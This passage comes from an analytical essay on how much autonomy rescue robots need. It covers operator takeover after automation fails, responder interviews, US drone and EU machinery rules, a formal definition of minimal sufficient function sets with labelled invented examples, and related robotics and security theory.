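Most of these robot studies leave out a risk that Onnasch and colleagues found by pooling experiments: automation that helps in routine operation can leave people worse at taking over when it fails. People also understood less of what was going on as automation increased.

If this holds for rescue robots, the results above from routine operation overstate the case for autonomy. A robot that searches by itself for an hour saves the operator effort, but when it gets stuck, the operator may need several minutes to work out where it is. *Evaluating Variable Autonomy for a Teleoperated Navigation Task in a Habituated Environment* (2025) found a similar trade-off in remote driving. The work was more efficient and less tiring when the robot decided when to switch autonomy levels, but operators were less aware of the situation than when they decided themselves. The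 three drone crews at Hurricane Ian who failed to notice a tilted camera fit the same pattern.

The effect may be weaker with rescue robots, because people tend to stop checking automation that almost always works, and few rescue robots are that reliable. CSIRO's operators expected trouble and knew where to look for it. When a tracked robot fails, it often just stops, which gives its operator time to study the map, while a pilot or chemical process operator may have only seconds to respond.

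The trade-off doesn't arise for functions that no person could take over, such as a legged robot's balance or its response to a lost link. Poor recovery by the operator is an argument against automating decisions that the operator is supposed to take back, such as driving past an obstacle or choosing where to search, but not against automating these functions.

None of the robot experiments tested this directly. Jiang and colleagues staged failures, but participants knew that watching for them was their job. The trained operators in the Birmingham maze had already practiced with the same sensor noise. In a proper test, a robot would search well for an hour or more while the operator did other work, then fail in a way the operator had never seen. Until someone runs such a test, the finding that supervised robots search better than undirected ones applies mainly to short missions with an expert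 who is already paying attention.

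## What responders ask for and what regulations require

Fire services buy robots without waiting for such a test. They go by what crews ask for, what other crews already use and what the law allows, none of which shows which autonomy level finds more people. These reasons are also easy to mix up. A crew that drives its robot by joystick may prefer to work that way, may own no other kind of robot, or may not be allowed to do otherwise.

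### Seven interviews from 2018

For their survey of rescue robots, Delmerico and colleagues interviewed seven experts in 2018. Three came from fire services or fire research in Rome, Rotterdam and Tokyo. Three were professors who work on disaster deployments, including Murphy, and one was a volunteer with the Swiss government's humanitarian aid agency. The interviewers asked what makes a robot useful in the field, what the next generation should do, and which parts of current research do not help responders.

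Ease of use was a major theme. Emanuele Gissi, a fire chief in Rome, said his service always tries to use "the simplest technology that is good enough to solve a specific problem." Crews need less training to use simpler technology, and it is generally more reliable in harsh conditions.

This resembles minimum sufficient autonomy, but the tool that is simplest to use may make more decisions, as a drone that steadies itself in the wind does. Gissi also wanted ground robots and drones that could "inspect and report back autonomously in harsh, wet, dusty, smoky conditions." He can have both simplicity and autonomy only if the autonomy works so well that the crew rarely has to think about it. Delmerico and colleagues point out that more autonomy lets the operator give simpler commands, but that a more complex system has more ways to fail.

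Robustness was the other main barrier. Gissi's service flew more than 2,000 drone missions between 2015 and 2017, but he said ground robots had not proved reliable enough for wide use. Before taking equipment to a disaster, he and Murphy both wanted it to reach at least level 8 on the nine-level technology readiness scale, which means a finished system that has passed its tests. Tetsuya Kimura, a professor who helps develop a robot competition, thought AI was not yet reliable enough for field use, but his view is a poor guide to the software of 2026. He also complained that researchers neglect endurance, reliability and safety because those are harder to write papers about than performance, and that criticism has probably aged better.

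The paper reports "a strong preference" for semi-autonomous behavior over full manual control, but attributes it to one person, Robbert Heinecke, a team leader with a fire brigade in the Rotterdam area. Semi-autonomy would demand less of the operator's attention and let one person do other work or run several machines. Heinecke also wanted a person to stay involved, because tasks change during a mission. No one cited in the paper asked for direct teleoperation, although it was the norm in the earthquake reports, so its use there is weak evidence that responders prefer it.

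Seven people are too few to represent responders in general, and most of these seven already worked with robots or with the people who build them. The paper groups their remarks by theme and doesn't report how many agreed on each point. The responders at Erftstadt, who had no experience with a ground robot, might have answered very differently.

Several other requests concerned results. Richard Brogle, the aid volunteer, wanted 3D maps of a building's interior within minutes. He also wanted robots that could outperform a search dog, for instance by crawling through gaps about 10 centimeters wide. Murphy wanted data to reach its users quickly. A designer could try to meet any of these with a skilled driver or with software.

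### What the German center builds and who uses it

The German Rescue Robotics Center has turned similar wishes into functions of its tracked robot: 3D mapping, obstacle avoidance, driving to a waypoint and autonomous exploration. The operator can control and supervise each of them. Surmann and colleagues report that since 2018, researchers and professional responders have held joint exercises every six months, partly to refine the requirements. The exercises simulate a building collapse or an industrial accident, and a mission takes about half an hour.

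Regular exercises reveal what responders need better than a single interview does, because people can react to a machine they have just seen working. But researchers have operated the robots in the center's real deployments so far, since the fire brigade has no training on experimental systems. Firefighters may reasonably want a simpler machine than researchers do, because someone who wrote the mapping software knows what to do when it freezes.

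Surmann and colleagues found the same gap in competitions, where developers rather than responders drive the robots. The center designed its own contest around jobs from a chemical accident, such as moving through smoke, finding hazard signs, opening a door, turning a valve and sealing a container. The list doesn't specify whether the operator or the software performs each function.

The center also insists on a good radio link even for robots that can already work with partial or full autonomy. People need the link to set up the mission, monitor it and take over in an emergency. A responder who asks for more autonomy may only want to drive less, and may still expect to see everything and be able to step in.

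### From wishes to purchases

Buyers often choose robots for reasons that have little to do with autonomy. Hisanori Amano of Japan's fire research institute told Delmerico and colleagues that Japanese fire brigades look first at reliability and endurance. More than half of the robot models in service there are usable by every member of the brigade, which helps because a robot that needs a specialist is useful only when the specialist is on shift.

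The robots Japanese fire departments most commonly own are remotely operated underwater vehicles, which let people without diver training take part in a search. These vehicles typically need manual piloting, and the departments were apparently willing to accept this as long as the operators didn't need diver training.

Transport also affects which robots responders choose. Murphy said ordinary commercial robots are easier to take on a plane and charge in the field than specialized ones. Brogle warned that a foreign team may have trouble importing unusual equipment and might do better to buy equipment on site. Kimura added that the choice often depends on who has political power. Delmerico and colleagues think responders who buy commercial models probably give up some autonomy for a cheaper, easier system. A fleet may therefore have little autonomy because its robots were chosen for being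 easy to transport.

None of these buying criteria specifies an autonomy level. The New York police rule on manual control comes closer, but it governs how officers use a robot once the department has it.

### The responsible pilot in American drone rules

The law limits these choices more directly for drones than for ground robots. In the United States, *Part 107* of the federal regulations (eCFR, 2016) covers civil drones under 55 pounds. Every flight must have a "remote pilot in command," who is directly responsible for it and has final authority over it. The pilot must be able to direct the drone and may be in charge of only one at a time. Either the pilot or a designated observer must watch the drone with the naked eye throughout the flight.

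These rules let software fly a whole mapping pattern, as long as the pilot can still redirect the drone. They don't prescribe an autonomy level, but they allow level 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's list for individual turns and photographs.

The same rules that limit how far a drone can act without human direction also indirectly require some onboard decision-making. The pilot must ensure that the drone poses no undue hazard to people, other aircraft or property if control fails for any reason. In practice, this usually means programming the drone to respond to a lost link, such as by landing or flying home.

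If the pilot at the collapsed car park stood across the street and the drone flew behind the building, the line-of-sight rule would require an observer on the far side, possibly inside the danger zone. The Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) *Part 91 Public Aircraft/Public Safety Operations Certificate of Waiver and Authorization (CoW/A)* (2025) describes a four-year waiver, available in two versions, that lets public safety agencies fly drones beyond sight without observers.

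In the cheaper version, the drone generally stays within 200 feet of the ground, or close to a building or another obstacle, where few other aircraft fly. It also needs a warning light and a receiver for the positions other aircraft broadcast. In the other version, the drone can go up to 400 feet, but the agency needs a radar, acoustic or camera system that can detect even aircraft that don't broadcast. About 87 percent of applicants fit the low-altitude version, and 13 percent have the detection systems. Unmanned Aerial Online's *What a Drone-as-First-Responder Waiver Requires, Section by Section* (September 2026) described the same two options.

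An agency can either buy a technical function or restrict the mission so that it doesn't need that function. The 87 percent figure suggests that many agencies can do useful work at low altitude. It doesn't prove that they want less technology, since price and paperwork probably explain much of the figure.

Both versions of the waiver are written for one pilot per drone, and the FAA decides case by case whether one pilot may fly several. A volunteer search team typically doesn't qualify, but it can apply for a similar waiver under Part 107. The trade publication DRONELIFE reports that the Part 107 waiver lets a pilot fly a drone out of sight up to a mile away.

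### What changes in an emergency

An emergency on the ground doesn't suspend these rules. Part 107 lets a pilot break any of them in an "in-flight emergency" that requires immediate action, but only as far as needed to deal with the emergency. "In-flight emergency" seems to mean trouble during a flight, such as a helicopter suddenly appearing. It probably doesn't cover flying a drone out of sight because a building has collapsed.

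A team can phone the FAA to request special approval for that. According to the FAA's *Emergency Situations* (2025), approval may take only minutes if the pilot will keep the drone in sight. Flying beyond sight takes longer to approve and typically requires the FAA to restrict other air traffic in the area first. A department that waits for a disaster to apply may therefore fly by hand and within sight on the first day because it has no permission for anything else. Someone reading the mission report later could mistake this for a judgment about the software.

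A proposed rule called Part 108 would make drone flights beyond the operator's sight routine, including those for public safety. The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* explains that drones would detect and avoid aircraft that broadcast their position. Certified operators, who carry out the higher-risk flights, would need a flight coordinator to oversee the aircraft and intervene if necessary. The coordinator would not need a pilot's certificate. Operators would also need procedures for a lost link, and the FAA would have to approve the flight area in advance. Advance approval is difficult for rescue teams because they can't predict where a building will collapse, though a fire department could perhaps get approval for its whole district.

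The FAA has until December 7, 2026 to issue the final rule. Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that it was still under review on December 3. In January, the FAA reopened public comment on when crewed aircraft should give way to drones and how the two should detect each other. If the rule takes effect as proposed, the legal minimum of human control will drop without any new evidence from rescue missions.

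The EU's 2018 basic aviation regulation does not cover search and rescue or firefighting flights by public authorities unless a member state chooses to include them, so national law often governs these flights in Europe. For ordinary civil flights in the lowest-risk category, the pilot or an observer normally has to keep the drone in sight, much as in the United States.

### Europe's rules for machines that drive themselves

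Aviation rules don't apply to a robot on tracks or legs. In the EU, such a robot is a machine, and *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), or the Machinery Regulation, sets the safety requirements for selling it or putting it into service. The regulation replaces a 2006 directive that assumed a driver or operator was responsible for a machine's movement. The new rules take effect on January 20, 2027, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a summary by the French workplace safety organization EUROGIP.

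The new machinery regulation provides for a supervisor who monitors an autonomous mobile machine from a distance. The machine must send the supervisor information and alerts, and the supervisor can stop and restart it, according to *The new machinery regulation is published*, from CEMA, the European farm machinery association. The requirement is in section 3.2.4 of Annex III, according to HMS Networks, a maker of industrial communication equipment.

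This requirement fits supervised autonomy well while the link works. A robot that has lost its link can't send alerts or receive a command to stop, so it is unclear how one that returns through a mine out of contact could comply. A farm robot can stop in the field until someone comes, but a rescue robot that stops may not be recovered for years.

The regulation exempts machines designed specially for the military or police, and some machines for nuclear sites and research laboratories, but it has no such exemption for fire or rescue services. A robot designed for a police bomb squad may therefore be exempt from the requirement, while a similar one designed for firefighters has to meet it. A research center that builds its own robot can't assume it is exempt either, because anyone who builds a machine and puts it into service for their own use counts as a manufacturer under the regulation.

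Adding autonomy later can also have legal consequences. A change to a machine, including to its software, is a "substantial modification" if the manufacturer did not plan for it and it creates a hazard or increases a risthat calls for new protective measures. If a fire service installed self-driving software on a joystick-controlled robot, the change might well meet this definition.

The regulation does mention emergencies, but these are "internal market" emergencies that affect trade across the EU. A collapsed car park is not one.

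EU lawmakers also revised the rules for AI in machines, effective July 27, 2026. According to EUROGIP, the Machinery Regulation and the EU's AI Act could both have applied to a device that avoids collisions or a camera system that detects people. Rescue robots use both technologies. To avoid the overlap, the revision moves machinery to a "sectoral approach," according to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*.

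| Rule | Person in charge | What that person must be able to do | Status on December 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Part 107 | Certified pilot, one per drone | Direct the drone; see it or have an observer who does | In force |
| US public safety waiver | Pilot, one per drone | Avoid other aircraft without having to see the drone | Available to qualifying agencies |
| US Part 108, for certified operators | Flight coordinator | Oversee the flight and intervene | Proposed; final rule due December 7 |
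| EU Machinery Regulation, for autonomous mobile machines | Supervisor | Receive alerts; stop and restart the machine | Takes effect January 20, 2027 |

All four rules protect a person's ability to step in, and they leave most of the division of work to the designer. Regulators are mainly concerned with harm to bystanders and other aircraft, and a robot can avoid that harm and still fail to find anyone. If a task needs more autonomy than the law allows, the team has to change the mission or apply for a waiver.

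### Whether acceptance is part of sufficiency

Operators' preferences and habits matter when choosing the minimum level of autonomy, even though they don't measure performance. A function that the operator has switched off does nothing for the mission, however well it did in tests. Drone pilots have turned autonomy off at disasters, and the Essen team left automatic driving off.

A designer who looks only at test results can pick the wrong function, because crews may not use one they distrust. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sophisticated return function brings a robot home in nine out of ten cases when the link fails. The crew distrusts it and enables it on only half of its missions. Without it the robot stays where it is, so the robot comes home 45 percent of the time. A cruder function, which backs the robot up along its own tracks, works in seven out of ten cases, and the crew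 always leaves it on. If the service needs at least 60 percent of its robots back, only the cruder function is sufficient.

This is a good argument for counting acceptance, but acceptance can change much faster than software. CSIRO's operators thought more highly of their robots after watching them work alone. If a few days of practice led the crew to enable the sophisticated function on nine missions out of ten, the robot would return 81 percent of the time. Acceptance depends on the crew and how much practice they have had, so it belongs with operating conditions such as terrain and link quality.

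A function isn't good just because crews accept it. The Hurricane Ian crews who missed the tilted camera probably trusted their software too much. A crew that switches off an unreliable function may be protecting the mission. To tell these cases apart, a fire service would have to log when operators turn each function on or off, why, and what happened next. Asking seven experts what they prefer is much easier, but it doesn't provide this information.

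## Whether the least capability for a task can be specified

A robot's functions work better or worse depending on the terrain, the communications link and how much the crew trusts them, so a designer has to specify these conditions before defining a minimum. The definition is then short. Applying it is harder, because a task can have several minima, and adding a function to an adequate robot can make it inadequate.

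### The definition

The designer starts with a task whose completion anyone can check afterwards. "Search the car park" is too vague, so the designer might instead write "Report the position of any person on the lowest level within 40 minutes, then bring the robot back." The designer then specifies the operating conditions, which might be rubble up to 20 centimeters high, darkness, an operator with 50 hours of practice, and a communications link that fails on one mission in ten.

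The designer then sets the required success probability, p, and the harm limit, h, which is the highest acceptable probability that the robot hurts someone or makes the accident worse, for instance by knocking a slab loose. Both are necessary because a robot that never left the van would meet the harm limit without finding the attendant, and a reckless robot might find him but then bring the deck down on him.

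Finally, the designer lists the functions the robot could have. For any set S of these functions:

- P(S) is the probability that the robot completes the task under the stated conditions with exactly those functions switched on.
- H(S) is the probability that it causes harm.
- S is sufficient if P(S) ≥ p and H(S) ≤ h.
- S is minimal if it is sufficient and no proper subset is. A proper subset is what remains after removing one or more functions.

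Checking every proper subset of a robot's functions is stricter than removing functions one at a time. Suppose a robot drives itself and has a display showing the operator where it is heading. The operator loses track of the robot without the display, and the display clutters the screen if the robot doesn't drive itself. Removing either function could leave the robot unable to do the task, even if removing both and driving by joystick would work. Removing functions one at a time is a reliable check only if removing a function never helps. With ten functions, that check takes ten comparisons, while a full check covers 1,023 proper subsets.

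*The Limits of Learning and Planning* (2022) similarly defines a system as "minimal sufficient" if taking anything away makes its tasks unsolvable. This is a yes-or-no test, but a rescue team usually needs the version with probabilities, since no robot is certain to succeed in rubble.

The answer also depends on how finely the designer divides the functions. If "obstacle avoidance" is one item, the robot either has all of it or none. If the designer lists stopping before an obstacle and steering around it as separate items, stopping alone may be enough.

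### Three functions, two minima

The numbers in this example are invented. A robot for the car park can have any combination of three functions: retracing its path when the link fails (R), avoiding obstacles (A) and driving to a waypoint (W). The required success probability is 0.90, and all eight combinations stay within the harm limit.

| Functions switched on | Success probability | Sufficient? |
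|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | No |
| A | 0.70 | No |
| W | 0.75 | No |
| R | 0.80 | No |
| R and W | 0.88 | No |
| R, A and W | 0.89 | No |
| R and A | 0.91 | Yes, and minimal |
| A and W | 0.92 | Yes, and minimal |

Two minimal sets of functions are sufficient, and neither contains the other. Both include obstacle avoidance (A), so every sufficient robot needs it under these conditions, although it helps least when it is the only function. Testing each function separately would not have shown that it is necessary. R and W add 20 and 15 points by themselves. If those gains were additive, the two together would reach 0.95, but they reach only 0.88. A and W add less than R and W when tested separately, yet A and W are the best-performing pair.

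The robot with all three functions falls short because the operator loses track of what it is doing. When the radio drops out for a few seconds while the robot is driving to a waypoint, the robot starts to retrace its path. When the signal returns, the operator sees it driving backwards and can't tell whether it is avoiding something, going home or malfunctioning. A team that built all three functions and tested only the complete robot would measure 0.89. It might then add a fourth function, even though switching one off would have solved the problem.

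One minimal set can also have more functions than another. If the requirement were 0.80, R alone would be one minimum, and A and W together would be another, because neither A nor W is sufficient alone. At 0.92, A and W together would be the only minimum. At 0.95, no set would be sufficient, and the team would have to improve a function or change the task.

### Choosing between two minima

The designer has to rank the two sets to call one of them the least. Since both include obstacle avoidance, the choice is between retracing and waypoint driving. Retracing happens when nobody can watch or stop the robot, but it only takes the robot over ground it has already crossed. Waypoint driving takes it over new ground and runs for much more of the mission. A fire commander worried about losing control might consider retracing riskier, while an engineer worried about falls might consider waypoint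 driving riskier.

The designer would do better to estimate the harm for each whole set of functions than to give each function a risk score and add up the scores. Adding assumes that the functions don't affect one another's risks, and the success figures show how easily functions interact. If R and A caused harm on 0.5 percent of missions and A and W on 2 percent, a commander could reasonably prefer R and A despite its slightly lower success rate. With a harm limit of 1 percent, A and W would not be sufficient.

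A ranking by risk can still conflict with one by weight, cost or training time. The definition limits the choice to two candidates, but someone has to decide which criterion matters most.

### Replacing one capability with another

Researchers have tried to compare robots exactly. Donald (1995), in *On Information Invariants in Robotics*, asked how much information a task requires, regardless of how a robot gets it, and offered a first approximation to a theory. A robot can get information from sensors, memory, computation, messages or changes it makes to its surroundings, and a designer can often use more of one and less of another.

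*Information Invariants for Distributed Manipulation* (Donald, Jennings and Rus, 1997) demonstrated this with two robots, Tommy and Lily, that push a large box in a straight line. The box turns if its center of friction is not between the two robots. In one method, each robot measures how hard it is pushing and sends the number to the other. They can work out from both numbers which way the box is turning, and one of them moves sideways to correct it.

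In another method, the robots exchange no messages. Each stores the initial angle between the box and the direction of pushing, then keeps measuring it with its contact sensors. If the angle changes, the box is turning. This replaces the communication link with a different measurement and one stored number.

Donald makes such comparisons formally using a "reduction." System A reduces to system B if a designer can do A's job by rearranging B's parts and adding only a little wiring. The amount of wiring allowed depends on how much data A produces.

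The pushing methods assume that both robots are on the same flat side of the box, know which way to push and can match their speeds. Donald and colleagues also say their theory is better developed for sensing than for action. But they count the mechanics of the task as a source of information, as designers of rescue robots often need to do. For example, the rope loop at the German chemical plant replaced precise positioning. A specification of the minimum therefore has to state the robot's tools and body as well as its software.

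### Ranking robots by what they can accomplish

*On Comparing the Power of Robots* (O'Kane and LaValle, 2006) compares whole robots. It describes a robot as a collection of simple abilities, such as driving forward until it touches a wall, and represents the robot's situation at any moment by everything it has done and sensed so far. To compare two robots with different sensors, a designer translates these histories into terms that matter for the task, such as how precisely each history determines the robot's position.

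Robot 2 "dominates" robot 1 if, whenever robot 2 is in at least as good a position as robot 1, it can reach a position at least as good as robot 1's next one, whatever robot 1 does. Then if robot 1 can complete the task, robot 2 can too. Some pairs of robots are not comparable, because each can do something the other can't.

O'Kane (2007), in *A Theory for Comparing Robot Systems*, applied this to robots that have a complete map but don't know where on it they are. A robot with a compass and a contact sensor can work out its position, but no program can do this if the compass is replaced with an instrument that only measures how far the robot has turned. O'Kane used results like these, together with the dominance relation, to classify 15 robot designs by whether they could do the task.

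This is a much stronger claim about a minimum than a field test can support, because it covers every possible program. But it holds only for fully known areas with straight walls and no obstacles standing inside them, which excludes a car park with pillars. Dominance also doesn't limit how many steps the stronger robot may take, so it could reach a casualty hours after the weaker one.

*Information Requirements of Collision-Based Micromanipulation* (Nilles, Pervan and colleagues, 2020) used the same framework for microscopic robots that push an object along a corridor. It compared a robot that knows every position with simpler designs that drive until they hit something, turn by a chosen angle and detect which side of the object they face. It also restated a rule from O'Kane and LaValle's theory, "adding primitives never hurts," where a primitive is one of the robot's simple abilities.

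In the car park example, adding R to A and W lowers success from 0.92 to 0.89. This doesn't contradict the rule, which assumes that the robot can ignore an ability it doesn't need. If the crew left R installed but switched it off, success would return to 0.92. The loss comes from having R switched on with an operator who can't ignore it. *Lattices of sensors reconsidered when less information is preferred* (Zhang and Shell, 2021) drops the assumption that more is always better, and orders sensors in a way that still works when extra information causes problems, such as a loss of privacy.

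In theory, a task may have one minimum or several. Sakcak, Timperi and colleagues (2023) proved in *A Mathematical Characterization of Minimally Sufficient Robot Brains* that a minimal internal system exists for given hardware and tasks, and that it is unique under some general conditions if systems that differ only in inessential ways count as the same. McFassel and Shell (2020), in *Every Action-Based Sensor*, found plans that have no single best description of what the robot must sense, only a set of alternatives. Neither result concerns an operator choosing among functions that each work some of the time, but a specification shouldn't assume that there is only one minimum.

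### Why the smallest program is hard to find

Even if a minimum exists, finding it may take too long. The clearest result concerns filters, which are simple programs that read a robot's observations one by one and keep track of something. For example, a filter might read "ramp up" and "ramp down" signals and report which level of a car park the robot is on. It could store every signal, but it only needs to store the current level.

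*A general class of combinatorial filters that can be minimized efficiently* (Zhang and Shell, 2022) describes the problem of finding the smallest filter. It starts with a working filter that has a finite number of states, where a state is what the filter remembers at a given point, and seeks the filter with the fewest states that handles every sequence of observations the original can handle and gives the same outputs.

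The obvious method is to merge states that never need to be told apart. But state 1 may be safe to merge with state 2, and state 2 with state 3, even though states 1 and 3 would give conflicting outputs. Only one of those pairs can then be merged, and a poor choice can block better merges later. Merging two states may also force the states that follow them to merge.

The problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in a time that grows only moderately with the size of the filter. The original proof shows that a fast method would also solve a well-known problem in which each point in a network must get one of three colors and no two connected points may share a color. Zhang and Shell show that choosing the groups and handling the forced merges are each enough to make the problem hard. They also identify types of filter that a computer can minimize quickly.

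Choosing hardware has the same difficulty. Shell, O'Kane and Saberifar, in *On the design of minimal robots that can solve planning problems*, keep the sensors fixed and look for the cheapest design that can carry out a plan. Finding that design is NP-hard even when the rule for calculating cost is very simple. *System design is an NP-complete problem* (2001) reached a similar conclusion about engineering in general and gave it as the main reason engineers settle for good-enough designs.

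That explanation is less convincing for a rescue robot with a short list of functions. Seven functions give only 128 combinations, which a computer could compare almost instantly if it had their success and harm rates. Getting those rates is difficult because each combination needs its own tests. Computational hardness matters more for the software inside a function, which can have thousands of states.

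### Censi's method for finding every minimum

A method that returns all the minima at once is more useful to a designer. In *A Mathematical Theory of Co-Design*, Censi (2015) describes each part of a machine by what it provides and what it requires. For instance, a battery provides energy and requires money and carrying capacity. The designer connects the parts, sets the performance the whole machine must deliver, and asks for the smallest requirements that achieve it.

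Censi distinguishes "minimal" from "least." An option is minimal if no other option is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. It is least if it is at least as good as every other option in every respect. There may be no least option, so the method returns the whole set of minimal ones. In the car park example, the designer would ask for a success probability of 0.90 and get back two sets, {R, A} and {A, W}.

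The method can also handle parts that depend on each other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot carries 5 kilograms of sensors and needs a battery that weighs 1 kilogram plus a fifth of everything the robot carries, including the battery itself. Starting from a battery weight of zero, the sensors require a 2-kilogram battery, which raises the load to 7 kilograms and the required battery to 2.4. The next steps give 2.48 and 2.496, and the weight approaches 2.5 kilograms, the smallest battery that works. If each extra kilogram of load required more than a kilogram of battery, the weight would grow forever, and no such robot would be possible.

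Circular requirements like this are common in rescue robots. In a coal mine, for instance, a scanner needs a bigger battery and a heavier housing, and the robot then needs more power to carry them.

Censi proved that if each part meets certain conditions, any combination of those parts meets them too. He also proved that if a designer can solve the problem for each part, there is a systematic way to solve it for the whole machine. The most important condition is monotonicity, meaning that asking for more performance never lowers the requirements. There is also a technical continuity condition, which a finite list of options meets automatically.

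Connecting parts also assumes that a part can always accept more than it needs. This is usually true of a motor connected to a strong battery, but often not of a person. If a detection program sends 40 alerts and the operator can check only ten, the extra 30 may make the operator worse at finding the casualty. A designer can still include the operator in the model, but the model must also include a limit on the number of alerts.

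The theory can include probabilities, but someone still has to supply them. One of Censi's examples treats the chances of reaching a target and avoiding a collision as performance, and the power and accuracy of the robot's sensing as some of the resources required. In *Charting the trade-off between design complexity and plan execution under probabilistic actions*, Saberifar, Shell and O'Kane similarly study how a robot's performance changes with the actions its designer gives it when those actions can fail. Censi points out that the relationship between performance and resources sometimes has to be found by experiment, as it does for software that maps surroundings with a camera. If the 0.91 in the car park example is wrong, the method will return the wrong minima.

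### Least privilege and least agency

Computer security has a much older rule about minimum capability. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) that every program and user should have "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job." They argued that this principle of least privilege limits the damage an error can do, reduces the ways programs can interfere with one another, and leaves fewer programs to check when someone misuses a privilege.

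All of these reasons apply to robots. Like a loose definition of minimum autonomy, though, the rule assumes that there is one least set of privileges and doesn't specify how reliably the program has to complete the job. Saltzer and Schroeder thought their principles worked best as warnings rather than absolute rules, so a design that breaks one deserves a closer look.

The idea has recently spread to AI agents, programs that use other software to carry out tasks. In December 2025, OWASP, which publishes lists of common software security risks, released one for agents. The list introduced a principle of "least agency," which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes as granting agents only the minimum autonomy needed for safe, bounded tasks. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) note in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* that OWASP had already raised the problem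 of "excessive agency."

Least agency is closer to minimum sufficient autonomy because it limits how much an agent does without a person, as well as which data and tools it can use. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* explains that an agent can be "working as designed" and still take steps a person would be unlikely to approve, for instance because its permissions are too broad. A robot that walks home across a damaged slab could also be working as designed.

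Both principles mainly limit what a system may do, but a robot's designer also decides what it is able to do. If the car park robot has waypoint driving installed but locked, the crew can unlock it in seconds. However, the scanner still adds weight, and a software fault might still start the function. If the designer leaves waypoint driving out, it can't start by mistake, but nobody can add it at the scene. The New York police rule requiring manual control limits only what a robot may do.

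So the minimum must be specified separately for the functions installed and the functions switched on. The car park robot could have R, A and W installed but run only A and W. It would meet the requirement as long as R had no effect while locked, although it would have one more function installed than it needed under the stated conditions.

Rescue robots also need different defaults from computer systems. Saltzer and Schroeder recommend that a computer refuse access unless someone has granted it, partly because users quickly notice when it wrongly refuses them. But a robot in a mine that loses its communication link and waits for permission to drive home may never come back. The safest default for a robot therefore depends on where it is.

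### When the disaster breaks the conditions

The strongest reason to distrust a specified minimum is that disasters rarely stay within the stated conditions. The army prepared its first robot at Pike River for dripping water, but the robot failed under a heavy gush. The borehole at Crandall Canyon changed shape overnight. A robot with only the functions required for expected conditions may lack those it needs when conditions change.

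The car park example can show how much margin a minimum has. Suppose the link failed on 10 percent of the missions behind the original figures. The table gives separate success rates for missions where the link holds and missions where it fails, then recalculates the overall rate for more frequent failures. These numbers are also invented.

| Functions | Link holds | Link fails | Total at 10% failures | Total at 20% | Total at 30% |
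|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R and A | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| A and W | 0.98 | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| R, A and W | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| A and W, with R locked until the link has been down for a minute | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.93 |

A and W score best of the three original sets when the link fails on 10 percent of missions, but they are no longer sufficient when it fails on more than about 13 percent. R and A remain sufficient up to 20 percent. The higher-scoring set therefore has less margin, which a designer could not have learned from the totals for the expected conditions alone.

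The objection holds for A and W, but it doesn't show that more functions always give more margin. With all three functions switched on, the robot is insufficient at every failure rate in the table. Some margin also has to come from hardware, such as better waterproofing at Pike River.

The designer can respond by widening the operating conditions before looking for the minimum. If the designer expects the link to fail on up to 20 percent of missions, R and A together are the only minimum among the original combinations. The designer can also require a certain success rate in each situation instead of on average, which would expose the 0.38 success rate of A and W when the link fails. But nobody can list everything that might happen, and wider conditions make the robot more expensive and can leave no solution. If the link may fail on up to 30 percent of missions, none of the original combinations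 is sufficient, so the crew would need a cable or a better function.

Another reply is to give the robot spare functions that stay locked until needed. In the last row of the table, retracing starts only after a minute without contact, so brief dropouts no longer confuse the operator. The robot then does better than either minimum at every failure rate. This assumes that the locked function works as well as before and causes no trouble while locked.

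Under the original conditions, though, the definition excludes this spare function, because A and W already reach 0.90 without it. A designer can justify keeping it only by stating wider conditions or requiring a safety margin. Spare functions alone therefore don't answer the objection, but they can be a good way to meet wider conditions without burdening the operator the rest of the time.

The crew also has to decide what unlocks each spare function. Saltzer and Schroeder describe locks that need two keys, held by different people. For an arm working beside a reactor, the operator and the safety officer might both have to approve automatic movement. They also describe a "prescript," a rule someone must follow before getting access, such as checking that nobody is in the robot's path. Neither works for retracing, because nobody can unlock it remotely once the link is gone, so the crew has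 to set the trigger beforehand, much as CERBERUS's supervisor gave robots a time budget before they went out of range.

A third reply is variable autonomy, which lets the minimum differ by situation. The car park robot might use functions A and W while the link holds, and R and A after it fails. It would need all three installed, though it would never run them all at once. The minimum would also have to include the ability to recognize that the link has failed and make the switch.

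This gives the crew some protection against situations nobody listed. If water starts running down the ramp, an operator who recognizes the problem and has practiced taking over can turn off waypoint driving and steer around the water. The protection is much weaker on the lowest level, where the radio fails, because the robot can switch only between functions it already has, using rules the crew chose before it went in.

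## Whether a minimum can be verified

The car park example used invented success rates. To call a real robot's autonomy minimal, a team would have to measure those rates and provide separate evidence that the robot makes only the decisions assigned to it.

| Claim | What it means in the car park | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency: the robot can do the task | With obstacle avoidance and waypoint driving, it succeeds on at least 90 percent of missions and stays within the harm limit | Many missions under the stated conditions |
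| Minimality: nothing could be removed | Without either function, or without both, it falls short | Many missions with functions switched off |
| Confinement: the robot never acts outside its allotted decisions | It never enters a new level before the operator approves | A check of every path through the decision software, or a safeguard that blocks forbidden actions |

A robot can meet one claim without meeting the others. It may complete a hundred missions while having functions it never needed, or have exactly the functions it needs but activate a locked one because of a software fault.

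### Standard tests for response robots

The most established tests of sufficiency come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and ASTM International, a standards organization. NIST's *Ground Robot Tests* describes a suite of more than 50 test methods for remotely operated ground, aerial and maritime robots. Each method has four parts:

- an apparatus, which is a cheap, reproducible version of a task, such as a ramp or a flight of stairs;
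- a procedure, which is a script for the operator;
- a metric, such as the number of repetitions completed and the time they took;
- a fault condition, which defines failure, such as a stuck vehicle or a software problem at the operator's controls.

In the sustained-speed test, the robot straddles a 24-meter line as it drives, goes around an obstacle and returns to the line. The apparatus comes in several sizes, with lanes 30 centimeters wide for robots meant for collapsed buildings and up to 2.4 meters wide for outdoor robots.

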